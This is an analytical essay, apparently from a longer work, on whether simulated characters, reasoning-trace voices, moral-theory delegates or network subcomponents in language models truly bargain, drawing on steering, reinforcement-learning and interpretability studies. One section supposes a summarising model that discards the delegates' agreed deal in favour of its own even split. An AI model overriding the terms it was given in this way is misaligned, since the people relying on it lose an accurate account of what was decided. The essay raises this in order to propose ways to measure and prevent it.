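An experimenter could test for a pull towards agreement by giving Bev a limit of $45 and leaving Owen's at $40, so that no price is acceptable to both. If they still make deals, something is overriding their aims. The experimenter could then present the same scene both as a complete short story and as the first chapter of a novel. Neither character knows which one they are in, so a higher deal rate in the short story would suggest that the plot is influencing the outcome.

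Another version could be based on the coin flip. The user would say that the next request will be a task the Assistant is known to like if Bev and Owen agree, and a dull one if they don't. In half of the runs, the tasks would be swapped. Both tasks should be harmless, to avoid triggering the aversion to harmful text. Bev and Owen have no stake in the user's next request, so if they agreed more often when a deal led to the preferred task, the cause would have to lie outside the story.

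Researchers should run all of these on the pre-trained model as well as the post-trained one. A bias that both share probably comes from the original training text, while one that appears only in the post-trained model comes from the training that shaped the Assistant. The pre-trained model may also be worse at keeping track of limits, so a difference in prices means little unless both models respond when Bev's limit changes. Researchers could also give the post-trained model the opening of the scene as plain text, with no user and no request. If the bias disappeared, it most likely came from the Assistant in its role as storyteller.

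## Viewpoints inside a single answer, and whether they trade or only argue

A user asked for Bev and Owen, and they disagree because the prompt gives them different limits. When a collector asks a reasoning model what to offer for Bev's card, without asking for any characters, the reasoning trace may still read as if one person were proposing $30 and another were objecting that the corner is soft.

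Kim and colleagues measured how common such exchanges are by giving six models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were reasoning models. The other four were ordinary instruction-tuned models, including DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1, and a version of Qwen-2.5-32B, which has the same base model as QwQ.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in every trace. Question-answering is a question followed later in the trace by its answer. A perspective shift is a move to a different idea or approach. A conflict of perspectives is a disagreement between two parts of the trace ("Wait, that can't be right"). Reconciliation combines conflicting views ("So perhaps both are true if").

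The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of traces in which a behaviour appeared more than once. Kim and colleagues compared traces for the same problem and adjusted for length, because any behaviour is more likely to recur in a longer trace.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | +34.5 | +45.9 |
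| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | no figure in the main text | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

R1 also showed these behaviours more often on harder problems. They were common on graduate-level science questions and rare on simple logic exercises.

The counts depend on Gemini's judgement. Its agreement with a human rater, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for conflict but only 0.66 for reconciliation and 0.63 for question-answering. GPT-5.2 agreed with Gemini more closely than the human rater did, but the two models could easily make the same mistakes in identifying reconciliation. Such mistakes matter here because reconciliation is the behaviour most like making a deal.

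### Making a model more conversational

Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversational style helps with reasoning by changing the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a much smaller model derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into separate patterns called features. From 32,768 features they picked number 30939, which is active on words like "Oh!" when someone is surprised or has just realised something. About 66 per cent of its appearances were in conversations.

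Each time the model produced a token, the researchers added s·d to the activations in one layer, where d is this feature's direction and s is the strength. They did this while the model tried 1,024 Countdown problems, in which it had to combine a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, it could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent at a strength of 10 and fell to 23.8 per cent at −10. The positive setting also added an average of about 2.2 question-and-answer exchanges, 1.2 perspective shifts, 1.1 conflicts and 0.4 reconciliations to each trace.

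In one problem, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it used 2.5, 1.5 and 3, which weren't among the numbers allowed. With steering, it tried one combination after another, writing "Wait" before many of them, until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). The steered trace reads at least as much like one person thinking aloud as like a group.

The doubled accuracy is weak evidence that a discussion solved the problems. Some of the gain may have come from making more attempts, or from checking them more often, since steering added nearly six checks per trace. The feature could also have caused the conversational wording and the better reasoning separately. Disturbing the network probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than random non-conversational ones. But that difference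 is much smaller than the 28-point gain from feature 30939.

The training experiments are better evidence that conversation is useful. Kim and colleagues trained a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown problems for 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Correct answers earned 90 per cent of the reward and correct formatting the other 10 per cent. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and questions and conflicts became more common although nothing rewarded them directly. Reconciliation hardly increased, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the approaches were competing rather than combining.

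In other versions of the experiment, the model first learned from worked examples. Some copies saw dialogues between personas such as an "extrovert mathematician" and an "analytical engineer", while others saw a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the models trained on dialogues solved about 38 per cent of problems, compared with 28 per cent for those trained on monologues. With a small Llama model, the figures at step 150 were 40 and 18 per cent.

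Both kinds of example led to the same correct answers, so the difference probably came from the format. But the mathematician and the engineer were both trying to reach 32, so neither had any reason to hold out for 31.

### How many voices there are

Gemini also divided each trace into voices and described their personalities and expertise. Kim and colleagues tested this on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers were close to the real numbers (a rank correlation of 0.86). It assigned 82 per cent of the tokens to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four.

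However, every one of those debates had at least two speakers. The test shows that Gemini can find several people in a real debate, but not whether it would also find several in an essay by one person who kept changing her mind.

One of the annotated traces suggests that Gemini may not divide reasoning into voices consistently. R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", and Gemini found seven voices in its reasoning, including one that generated alternatives and one that guarded the original meaning. The same run of lines appears twice in the annotated version, and Gemini divided it among five voices the first time but gave it all to a single voice the second time.

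By step 120, the small Countdown model had begun to write "we" in its traces. Kim and colleagues interpret this as two personas recognising that they are a group, but the model may simply be following a convention of mathematical writing, where people working alone often write "we".

Kim and colleagues write that their "goal is not to take sides" on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. They point out that this distinction is also unclear in some theories of human thought, according to which people learn to reason by internalising conversations with others.

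That is a reasonable position for a study of accuracy. The number of voices matters more for bargaining, because one party has to make an offer and another has to be able to refuse it. If Gemini can assign the same lines to either five voices or one, it may be impossible to tell who conceded anything.

### The difference between arguing and trading

Suppose one voice in the collector's trace proposes opening at $30. Another mentions the soft corner, and the first voice lowers its figure to $25 because it now thinks the card is worth less. If the corner turned out to be fine, the first voice would have a reason to go back to $30.

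Now suppose the voices want different things. Thrift wants to open with a low offer and mention the corner. Courtesy wants the collector to stay on good terms with Bev, so it prefers a higher offer and no complaints. Thrift says it will keep quiet about the corner if Courtesy agrees to $25, and Courtesy accepts.

Neither has persuaded the other. Thrift still thinks the corner is worth mentioning, and Courtesy still thinks $25 is rather low. If Courtesy went back on the $25, Thrift would have a reason to bring up the corner again. This makes the exchange a trade rather than an argument, because each concession depends on getting something back and not on being persuaded.

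None of the four behaviours that Kim and colleagues counted requires a trade. A judge might well count the deal between Thrift and Courtesy as reconciliation, but it would also count a discovery that both sides were partly right. Gemini also counted twelve social roles from a standard scheme for studying small groups, including agreeing, disagreeing, making suggestions and giving help. The scheme has no category for a conditional offer. A trace could therefore score highly on every measure without containing a trade, and the measures wouldn't single out a trace that did contain one.

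The long annotated traces don't seem to contain any concession made in return for another. In a chemistry problem, for example, one voice makes a factual correction by pointing out that a compound isn't benzene, and accepting the correction doesn't depend on getting anything in return.

Rewriting a sentence leaves more room for competing preferences. In R1's trace, one voice proposes "deep-seated hatred", and another objects that "deep-seated" wasn't in the original. A third says to stick to the original meaning. Gemini coded that last remark as reconciliation, but the objection had simply won. Later, a voice announces a "final choice" that includes "blazing inferno", but another suggests that an inferno might be too strong, and the trace moves on to other options.

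R1 finally chose "I hurled my hatred into the flames." Neither voice offered one word in exchange for the other, though the result resembles a deal because the voice arguing for drama got a forceful verb and the voice protecting the meaning got a plain noun. A researcher could test for trading by editing the trace to rule out "hurled" and having the model continue many times. If the dramatic voice then insisted on "inferno" again, that would look more like a trade, but it wouldn't be conclusive, since a single writer who lost a strong verb might also look for a stronger noun.

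Trades are hard to find in these traces, probably because most of the problems have one right answer and every voice is looking for it. A voice that gave up a correct step in exchange for a favour would make the answer worse, so training for accuracy should discourage it. Trades are more likely when the request contains competing aims, such as buying a card cheaply and staying friends with the seller.

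### Delegates for different moral theories

Philosophers have proposed deliberately setting up this sort of negotiation for people who don't know which moral theory is right. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) suggest imagining a parliament whose delegates represent the theories, and treating whatever it would decide as the right choice. Someone who thinks a theory has a 60 per cent chance of being true would give it 60 per cent of the delegates.

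Under ordinary majority rule, delegates for a theory with 60 per cent of the seats could win every vote and ignore the others. Newberry and Ord therefore favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes. Minority delegates can then bargain with their votes, because changing them changes the odds.

*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats a decision under moral uncertainty as a bargain between parts of a person, each committed to a different moral theory. It uses a version of Nash's solution in which a theory's bargaining power depends on how likely the person thinks it is to be true.

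The usual alternative involves no bargaining. *Accounting for Context* (2026) defines a metanormative theory as a rule that ranks actions using a person's confidence in each of a set of moral theories and each theory's evaluation of the actions. One such rule averages the evaluations, weighted by confidence. The paper also adjusts the confidence levels to suit the situation, which can reduce a theory's influence, also without bargaining. In one example, confidence is higher in utilitarianism at first, but much higher in deontology, an ethics of duties, after the adjustment.

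### A trade over money and Saturdays

Suppose Priya has £1,000 to give away and ten free Saturdays, and is equally drawn to two moral views, each represented by a delegate. Impact wants her to spend the money on malaria nets and the Saturdays raising more money. Loyalty wants her to give the money to the hospice that looked after her father and spend the Saturdays with her elderly aunt.

Impact gets 8 points for getting its way on the money and 2 for getting its way on the Saturdays. For Loyalty, the money is worth 2 points and the Saturdays 8. A viewpoint that gets half of what it wants on either issue gets half the points for it.

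| What Priya does | Impact | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Splits both the money and the Saturdays evenly | 5 | 5 |
| Gives the money to malaria nets and the Saturdays to her aunt | 8 | 8 |
| Gives the money to the hospice and spends the Saturdays fundraising | 2 | 2 |

Both delegates do better if Impact gives up the Saturdays in return for the money than if they split each issue down the middle, although that sounds fair. Neither has to think better of the other's theory to make the trade. If they got nothing without a deal, this trade would also be Nash's solution, with the product of their payoffs at 64, compared with 25 for the even split.

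The example also shows that a good outcome doesn't prove anyone traded. If the two theories' points are comparable, a single planner who added them up would choose the same arrangement, because 16 is more than 10. In script mode, the model could add up the points this way without either delegate's offers affecting the result.

Bargaining and averaging give different answers when Priya leans heavily towards one view. If p is her confidence in Impact's view, and both delegates again get nothing without a deal, the weighted version of Nash's solution maximizes Impact's score to the power p times Loyalty's score to the power 1 − p. The result is still the trade for any p between 20 and 80 per cent. At 90 per cent, Impact gets all the money and half the Saturdays, for scores of 9 and 4. Maximizing the weighted average would give Impact everything, for scores of 10 and 0.

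The disagreement point makes a large difference, as it did for Bev. If the delegates failed to agree, proportional chances voting would give Impact a 90 per cent chance of winning each issue, so Impact could expect 9 points without a deal and Loyalty could expect 1. With these fallbacks, the weighted solution gives Impact the money and about 84 per cent of the Saturdays, and the scores are roughly 9.7 and 1.3. Loyalty still gets slightly more than it would from the weighted average.

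Bargaining can work even when the two theories don't measure value on the same scale. Under bargaining, a theory Priya considers very improbable is also less able to determine her choice just by implying enormous stakes. However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that averaging is better overall.

### Whether simulated delegates would find the trade

A language model could play Impact and Loyalty in separate contexts, each with its own theory and points. The delegates would have to discover that they care most about different issues before they could find the trade.

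There is some reason to doubt that viewpoints inside a single answer would trade. *Mind or Message?* (2026) tested what simulated agents understand about each other's priorities. When asked what its partner believed about its priorities, an agent gave the partner's reported belief 72.5 per cent of the time, but the partner's beliefs were correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. The paper suggests that both agents keep track of what the conversation has made public, and neither forms an independent picture of the other's private priorities.

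The agents may also have assumed that their partners understood them. Their answers matched their own real top priorities 68.8 per cent of the time, which isn't significantly different from 72.5 per cent. Either way, Impact and Loyalty might discuss giving articulately without either realising that the other would be happy to trade.

Having the delegates announce their points may not be enough. The car buyers and sellers that Cosentino and colleagues simulated often understood the other side's priorities and still got little back for their concessions. Priya's problem is simpler, with two issues instead of ten, so it would be a good test of whether models can make this kind of trade at all. An experimenter could count how often the delegates reach 8 points each, then change Loyalty's points to 8 for the money and 2 for the Saturdays. Both delegates would then care mostly about the money,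 so they would gain nothing from a swap. If they still gave Loyalty the Saturdays, they would probably be copying a familiar kind of compromise.

Experiments in which models discuss moral dilemmas test how a parliament debates more than how it makes deals. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of identical agents discussed dilemmas for six rounds and ended up more willing than a single copy of the same model to approve of breaking a moral rule for the greater good. Human groups show a similar shift, though the paper finds that the causes usually differ.

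This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a parliament of models. The agents weren't delegates for opposing theories, but if discussion pushes models towards utilitarian answers, Loyalty might drift towards Impact's view before any bargaining began. Priya would have given Loyalty half the seats, but the vote might only look like a compromise, because by the end of the debate nobody would be using those seats to argue for Loyalty's view. The experimenter could check for this by asking Loyalty in private, before and after, how many points each issue is worth, since a trade shouldn't change those numbers.

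Agreement through a moderator is harder to classify. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) report an experiment in which agents accepted a moderator's integrated proposal about a moral dilemma. They interpret this as the agents revising their positions after the moderator addressed their objections, which would be persuasion. But if an agent kept its objection and accepted because the proposal gave it something else, the result would be closer to a trade. Acceptance alone doesn't show which happened, and an agreeable model might accept for neither reason.

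The main method that Cooper and Velásquez propose could help bring both sides into the discussion. A single model reasons in five steps: name a protagonist, list everyone with a stake, work out the consequences two steps ahead, state what is uncertain, and only then decide. In ordinary reasoning about 100 everyday dilemmas, the models mentioned at most one person with a stake in up to 31 per cent of cases. With the five steps, this fell below 1 per cent for all four models. The method would make Priya's aunt more likely to come up, but being listed doesn't allow her, or Loyalty on her behalf, to refuse anything.

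### When the final summary overrides the deal

Suppose Impact and Loyalty agree to the trade. A user usually wants a recommendation instead of a transcript, so the model reads the discussion and writes something like "Give £500 to each cause, and spend every other Saturday with your aunt."

That sounds balanced, but it lowers both scores from 8 to 5. Nothing in the transcript prevents it, because the deal, like Bev's sale, is only text in the context. A model that has learned to treat equal splits as fair might prefer one even after both delegates have rejected it.

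The same thing can happen when all the voices are in one reasoning trace, as with the abandoned "final choice" in R1's trace. In Solo Performance Prompting, the final version could also differ from the draft the participants approved.

To measure how much the last step determines the recommendation, a researcher could prepare several transcripts that are identical except for the agreed terms. In one, Impact gets all the money and Loyalty all the Saturdays. In others, Impact gets £800 and two Saturdays, or £600 and four. The model would then write many recommendations from each transcript. If the recommendations follow the terms, the agreement has some influence on them. If the model keeps telling Priya to give £500 to each cause whatever the terms, the summariser is making the decision and using the delegates' negotiation only as background.

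An experimenter can also make the deal harder to ignore. A program could record the terms once both delegates accept them, then reject any recommendation that doesn't match, much as NegotiationArena makes its trades final. Or it could send the recommendation back to Impact and Loyalty and let either refuse it. This check depends on the delegates' judgment, since a delegate that approves anything reasonable-sounding would approve the even split. There should probably also be a way to overrule the delegates, in case they agree on something illegal or on spending £2,000 that Priya doesn't have.

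Trades between decisions made at different times are even easier to break. If Priya gives the money away in March, Loyalty has to wait until the summer for most of its Saturdays. If she then starts a new conversation to ask the model how to spend them, the new delegates will have no record of the deal unless someone copies it into the context. An even split of the Saturdays would leave Impact with 9 points in total and Loyalty with 4. A Loyalty delegate that expected this should refuse the trade in March, or ask for half the money.

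## What subcomponents of the weights do instead of exchanging offers

Priya's delegates negotiate in text, so a reader can see what Impact offered and what Loyalty refused. Shard theorists suggest that something similar may happen unseen between shards, the learned computations that they think steer a network's behaviour in particular contexts. Udell and Noosphere89 explain that when a shard leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits that implement it, so similar situations are more likely to activate it again. A baby that has enjoyed juice might develop a shard that makes it reach for any juice pouch it sees.

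A shard that simple couldn't negotiate with anything, and Udell and Noosphere89 apply the claim about negotiation only to more sophisticated ones. They reason that if shards make up an appreciable fraction of a large network, some could be intelligent enough for negotiation games to model their interactions well. This might help explain akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) and the way people's values change when they reflect on morality.

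A model can be good without being literally true, though. Biologists model the evolution of fighting as a game between strategies, and the model works even if no animal chooses its strategy. Game theory might likewise predict the balance between shards even if they never make offers.

### Hidden Oreos and bids for doughnuts

In an interview on the AI alignment podcast AXRP, the shard theory researcher Quintin Pope discusses a person who keeps Oreos out of sight so that she won't eat them. Some of her shards are active when she thinks about her health in general, and others when there is an Oreo in front of her. The first group leads her to hide the Oreos, which prevents the second from becoming active. Someone who simply weighed the pleasure of an Oreo against the harm to her fitness would have no reason to hide it.

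The health shards act strategically, but they don't bargain, because they don't offer the Oreo shards anything. A bargain might be one Oreo on Saturday in return for none during the week, and the Oreo shards could hold out for two.

Shard theorists have also described moral reflection in a way that comes closer to a deal. Suppose someone's everyday values, such as not stealing, don't help her decide which charity to support. She considers utilitarianism, which would help her choose but also has implications for stealing. In this account, her older values allow the new one to form on the condition that it doesn't overrule them in the cases they already cover. Where they conflict, she modifies the new value, limits its scope or rejects it. But a single person adjusting a principle to fit her other beliefs would go through the same steps.

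Sceptics doubt that shards use sophisticated game theory with each other, even in the brain. One shard that plans ahead might take over, or several might merge into a single planner. Or the shards might each be too simple to think strategically but together form an agent that can. Any of these agents might hide the Oreos, or turn down a law school it expected to make it more selfish, just to protect its existing aims, so such behaviour is weak evidence of negotiation.

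Pope used to think shards would make every trade and sign every insurance contract that benefited them. He now thinks this would take far too much computation, because the shards would have to predict which contexts the agent will be in and how active each shard will be there. Just 20 yes-or-no facts about a situation give more than a million possible contexts. Shards could still make a few deals that take little computation for common situations, and Pope does compare human values to "negotiated coalitions". But he also compares neural networks to ensembles, which combine the outputs of several predictors into one answer and don't require a deal to do so.

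Shard theorists often say that shards "bid" for plans, which is a weaker claim than that they negotiate. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* tries to quantify the bids. In its example, a shard called Fatman bids for doughnuts and one called Littleboy bids for staying thin. A doughnut in the room gives Fatman 10 bids and Littleboy 1, a doughnut in the next room gives them 5 and 1, and a mirror gives them 1 and 10. When all three are present, Fatman outbids Littleboy by 16 to 12 if the bids add up and by 50 to 10 if they multiply.

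Neither rule involves an offer. Fatman has more bids because there are doughnuts nearby, and Littleboy has no way to get anything in return for letting Fatman win. The framework allows for shards that can see each other's plans and perhaps commit to them. Experiments would have to settle whether this happens, and real reinforcement-learning agents may not be advanced enough to have commitment devices.

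### How a transformer combines its parts

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, also work largely by addition. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed an influential way of analysing a network in terms of it.

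The two main kinds of layer are attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, using several attention heads in parallel. MLP layers process information at one token position. When Bev is about to name a price, an attention head might find her $20 limit in the prompt and add a vector that represents it. An MLP layer might then add another vector that makes prices above $20 more likely. As *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) explains, each attention head and each MLP neuron adds its own term to the total.

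After the last layer, the network multiplies the total by a fixed matrix to get the logits. If x₀ is the vector it started with, c₁ to cₙ are the components' contributions and U is the matrix, then:

logits = U(x₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ) = Ux₀ + Uc₁ + … + Ucₙ

Each component therefore has a direct effect on the logit of every token, and the final logit is the sum of these effects. Most models rescale the sum of the components' vectors to a standard size before computing the logits, so a component that adds a very large vector weakens the effect of all the others. The logit is an exact sum of separate effects only if one treats the scaling factor as fixed.

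Components also have indirect effects, because each layer works from the residual stream, a total that includes what earlier layers added. *Transformer Circuits*, a set of notes on the framework, likens it to a shared whiteboard. Layers respond to it nonlinearly. An MLP neuron might do almost nothing until part of the total passes a threshold, and an attention head might draw on a different earlier token because of something a previous layer added. Removing one component might therefore make the contributions of later ones quite different.

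*Talking Heads* analyses one example of how layers communicate, a mechanism in two language models that selectively inhibits items in the context. The models represent features in small subspaces of the residual stream (sets of directions within the vector), where later layers read them. In a scene with several things for sale, such a signal might make the model less likely to mention an item that Bev has already sold.

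Signals like these are messages in the same broad sense as a thermostat's signal to a boiler. What the sender of an offer does next depends on whether the recipient accepts, but a signal can lower the probability of a word without any reply.

### A compromise without an offer

Suppose the model is about to write Bev's next price and has only three options: $35 (A), $25 (B) and $30 (C). Suppose also that each price is a single token and that only two components affect their logits. These numbers are invented.

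| | A: $35 | B: $25 | C: $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Component 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Probability | about 11% | about 11% | about 79% |

Component 1 gives its highest score to the high price and component 2 to the low one, yet the model usually writes the price in the middle. Bev may well be compromising with Owen, but the components only add their scores. Component 1 contributes 4, 0 and 3 whether or not component 2 is there. Without component 2, those same scores would make the probability of $35 about 72 per cent.

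If further training multiplies component 1's scores by 4, they become 16, 0 and 12. The sums become 16, 4 and 15, so the model writes $35 about 73 per cent of the time and $30 about 27 per cent.

If the scores were payoffs to two bargainers who would each get zero without a deal, Nash's solution would be $30 in both cases. The payoffs at $30 multiply to 9 before the change and 36 after it, while those at the other two prices multiply to zero both times. Multiplying a bargainer's payoffs by 4 only changes their units, so Owen can't get the card for less by counting his gains in quarters instead of dollars. A component, however, can change the price by contributing larger numbers.

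A version of Nash's formula fits the components' scores, but it also fits any two scores that someone adds together, including a student's marks on two exams, so the fit is not evidence that the components made each other offers. The model converts logits into probabilities by taking exponentials, and the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. If we define each component's payoff as the exponential of its score, the most probable price is always the one with the highest product of payoffs. Multiplying component 1's scores by 4 then amounts to giving it four times the bargaining power.

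Adding scores also takes no account of a disagreement point. Suppose component 2 could get 3.5 without a deal. A bargainer with that fallback would refuse $30, which is worth only 3 to it. We could subtract 3.5 from each of component 2's scores, as Nash's formula does. The sums would fall to 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, but the probability of $30 would still be about 79 per cent, because only differences between logits matter.

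A component can nearly veto an option by giving it a very low score. If component 2 gave $30 a score of −20, the model would almost never write $30, and would choose between $35 and $25 with equal probability. But the low score doesn't prompt a better offer, as a refusal in a negotiation might, and component 2 can't revise the score in response to one.

The components also cannot walk away, because the program always draws a token. Bev can walk away only if the model writes that she does, and both components may affect the probability of those words.

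### How a network could bargain internally

So far the example includes only direct effects on the logits. The strongest case for literal bargaining is that a network can carry out complicated procedures over its many layers, and negotiation could be one of them.

In a large model, a circuit in layer 5 might add a vector that represents a proposal of $35. A circuit in layer 10 could compare the proposal with its own threshold and add a vector that represents a refusal. In response to the refusal, layer 15 would add a proposal of $30, layer 20 would add an acceptance, and the last layers would raise the logit for $30. If layer 10 had added an acceptance of the $35, layer 15 would have left the proposal unchanged.

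This would be bargaining by the standard used for Bev. That standard didn't require consciousness or real money from her, so it would be inconsistent to require them from a circuit. The offers would count even if no one could read them, because a vector could represent "$30 if you drop your objection" as well as a sentence could.

While a standard transformer computes a token, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Layer 10 can use the output of layer 5, but its own output can't reach layer 5. In a negotiation, the party that made the first proposal would therefore need a second circuit in a later layer, such as the one in layer 15, to continue.

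The rounds could also span several tokens, with a proposal made at one token answered at the next. Even then, layer 5 can use only what earlier layers computed at previous tokens, so layer 10's reply can reach it only by affecting which token the program draws. A reasoning trace with thousands of tokens would allow many such exchanges, and they wouldn't have to look like offers in the text.

Working through the next few offers internally could help a model writing the card scene predict what Bev will say now. That negotiation would be between Bev and Owen, represented in the activations before either of them spoke. It would be an unwritten part of the scene, and it wouldn't show that circuits with aims of their own were bargaining over what the model writes.

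Training also seems unlikely to produce real negotiation between circuits. It adjusts all the weights to improve the same overall score, so no circuit has a separate payoff to protect by refusing an offer. Shard theorists could reply that training strengthens the circuits that were active when the model scored well, so circuits active in different contexts may come to steer the model in different directions. Their aims could then conflict, but they still wouldn't have a reason to reach agreement through offers. If $30 is the best price to write, a circuit that computes $30 directly would get the same reward in fewer steps.

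Redescribing a network can also make it look like several parties. Shard theorists have pointed out that a three-layer transformer could be one agent, or three agents that pass messages to each other, and that training would go exactly the same way under either description. They find the second description useful when the layers specialise in different tasks. But since the arithmetic is the same, anyone who calls the messages offers has to justify it by what the messages do.

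### What would count as evidence

A researcher looking for bargaining inside a model would first have to identify the parties. The network's circuits may be too entangled to separate into parties, with each contributing to almost everything the model does. Or the network might compute a single response suited to the situation, so there are never competing plans to negotiate over.

If there were two separable circuits with conflicting effects, researchers could next test whether their signals worked as offers. In the layer example, they could replace the $35 proposal with a $30 proposal recorded from another run, which should make layer 10 more likely to accept. They could also delete the refusal but keep the original proposal. If layer 15 still switched to $30, it wasn't responding to the refusal.

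These two results would show that the circuits communicate, but an inhibition signal might also produce them. A third test would change one circuit's fallback, meaning what it gets without a deal, if researchers could find anything in the network that represented this. If the circuits were bargaining, a circuit with a better fallback should require a better price, even if its scores for the available prices stayed the same. If the network only summed the circuits' scores, changing the fallback would make no difference, as the earlier example showed.

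A trade across two decisions, like the one between Impact and Loyalty, would be even more convincing. Suppose one circuit stopped favouring a formal word early in a sentence, and another then stopped opposing a formal word near the end. Researchers could intervene to make the second circuit oppose the later word anyway, breaking the apparent deal. If the first circuit then favoured formality more strongly in the next sentence, but didn't do so when the same word choice had an unrelated cause, its earlier restraint would look like a conditional concession.

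The tests should include text that has nothing to do with negotiation. A network writing the card scene will represent Bev's offers because it needs them to continue the story, and a researcher searching the activations for "offers" would probably find those. An offer that appeared while the model was writing a recipe, and passed the tests above, would be much harder to dismiss as a representation of a character's offer.

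The account also has to predict better than a simpler one. According to *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, a particular shard account fails if no consistent rule relating contexts to bids predicts what the agent does, or if the rule is little more than a list of every situation and the agent's move in it. Negotiation adds offers, replies and fallbacks to the bids, so it needs to explain something the bids alone can't.

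### Two goals in a maze

Researchers have found good evidence of competing goals in at least one small network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. It has 3.5 million parameters and isn't a language model or a transformer. During training, the cheese was always in the top right of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

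They looked at 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the corner and the cheese at some point along its route. Always guessing the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and both the straight-line and walking distances from the decision point to the cheese. The choice therefore depends partly on context, as shard theory predicts.

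The statistical model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted scores and converts the total into a probability. It removed more than a third of the errors with no terms for offers or replies. The regression describes the network's behaviour and doesn't prove that the network's circuits add their influences in the same way. But the straight-line distance to the cheese still mattered after the researchers took the walking distance into account. Cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away, so its pull looks more like a reaction to something visibly close than part of a calculated deal.

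Mini and colleagues then found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of activations. To test what the 11 channels did, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision point in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

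The researchers could also redirect the network by setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The network then often headed for the part of the maze that matched the edited activation instead of the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked best, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they hadn't found.

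The edited activation acts like a false report of where the cheese is. It isn't an offer to the corner-seeking circuits, and Mini and colleagues don't report any exchange between the two goals. It would also be hard to count the parties. The 11 channels all track the same cheese, so treating them as 11 negotiators would make little sense, but treating cheese-seeking as a single party would mean including the circuits that nobody has found yet.

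In some mazes, the network steered the mouse to neither the cheese nor the corner. This could happen because two influences each pulled the mouse partway in a different direction, or because two bargainers failed to agree and both ended up worse off. Without evidence of a proposal or a refusal, the first explanation is simpler.

### What has turned up in language models

The evidence from language models is similar. Kim and colleagues increased disagreement and reconciliation in a reasoning model's traces by adding a vector to its activations. This required no negotiation between the vector and any other part of the network. The mechanism in *Talking Heads* does involve communication between layers, but the signals represent features of the context, such as which items to inhibit.

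Pope also notes that a transformer usually still works fairly well when researchers swap two adjacent layers in the middle. He takes this as a sign that the layers behave somewhat like independent members of an ensemble. Negotiation is more sensitive to order, since a reply has to come after the offer. But swapping layers 5 and 6 wouldn't disrupt an exchange between layers 5 and 10, so the result is evidence only against negotiations that depend on the exact order of neighbouring layers.

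No published interpretability result seems to show two subcomponents exchanging offers. This is limited evidence against such exchanges, because few researchers have looked for them and an offer spread across many layers would be easy to miss. But the mechanisms researchers have found can produce apparent compromises without bargaining, so the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks a particular compromise required it.

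### Characters and subcomponents compared

The table compares characters like Bev and Owen with the subcomponents that researchers have found so far. The right-hand column would have different entries for a network with a working internal protocol.

| | Characters in the text | Subcomponents of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | The prompt or story gives them, as with Bev's $20 limit. | Researchers infer them from which outputs a component makes more likely. |
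| Messages | Offers and replies in words, which can affect the other character's next line. | Vectors added to the residual stream, which later layers can use. Known examples carry information or inhibit something. |
| Refusal | Bev can reject an offer and wait for a better one. | A component can lower an option's score, but the program still draws a token. |
| Fallback | Bev can keep the card or sell it to someone else. | A sum of scores has no disagreement point. |
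| Commitment | The text can record a deal, and a program can enforce it. | Fixed weights make responses consistent, but researchers haven't found anything that works as a promise. |
| Persistence | Characters last as long as the context contains the text that defines them. | The weights stay the same between conversations, while the activations depend on the current text. |

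## How a written negotiation and the weights affect each other

Different models given the same instructions, goods and price limits tend to settle on different prices. For *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann and colleagues had five models play buyer and seller against each other and themselves, in 15,000 negotiations over the same 600 products. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 took 77.0 per cent of the surplus in its deals, while DeepSeek-V3 took 49.6 per cent. In the card sale, those shares would mean prices of about $35.40 and $29.90. o3 opened at about three times its limit, and the other models opened at about twice theirs.

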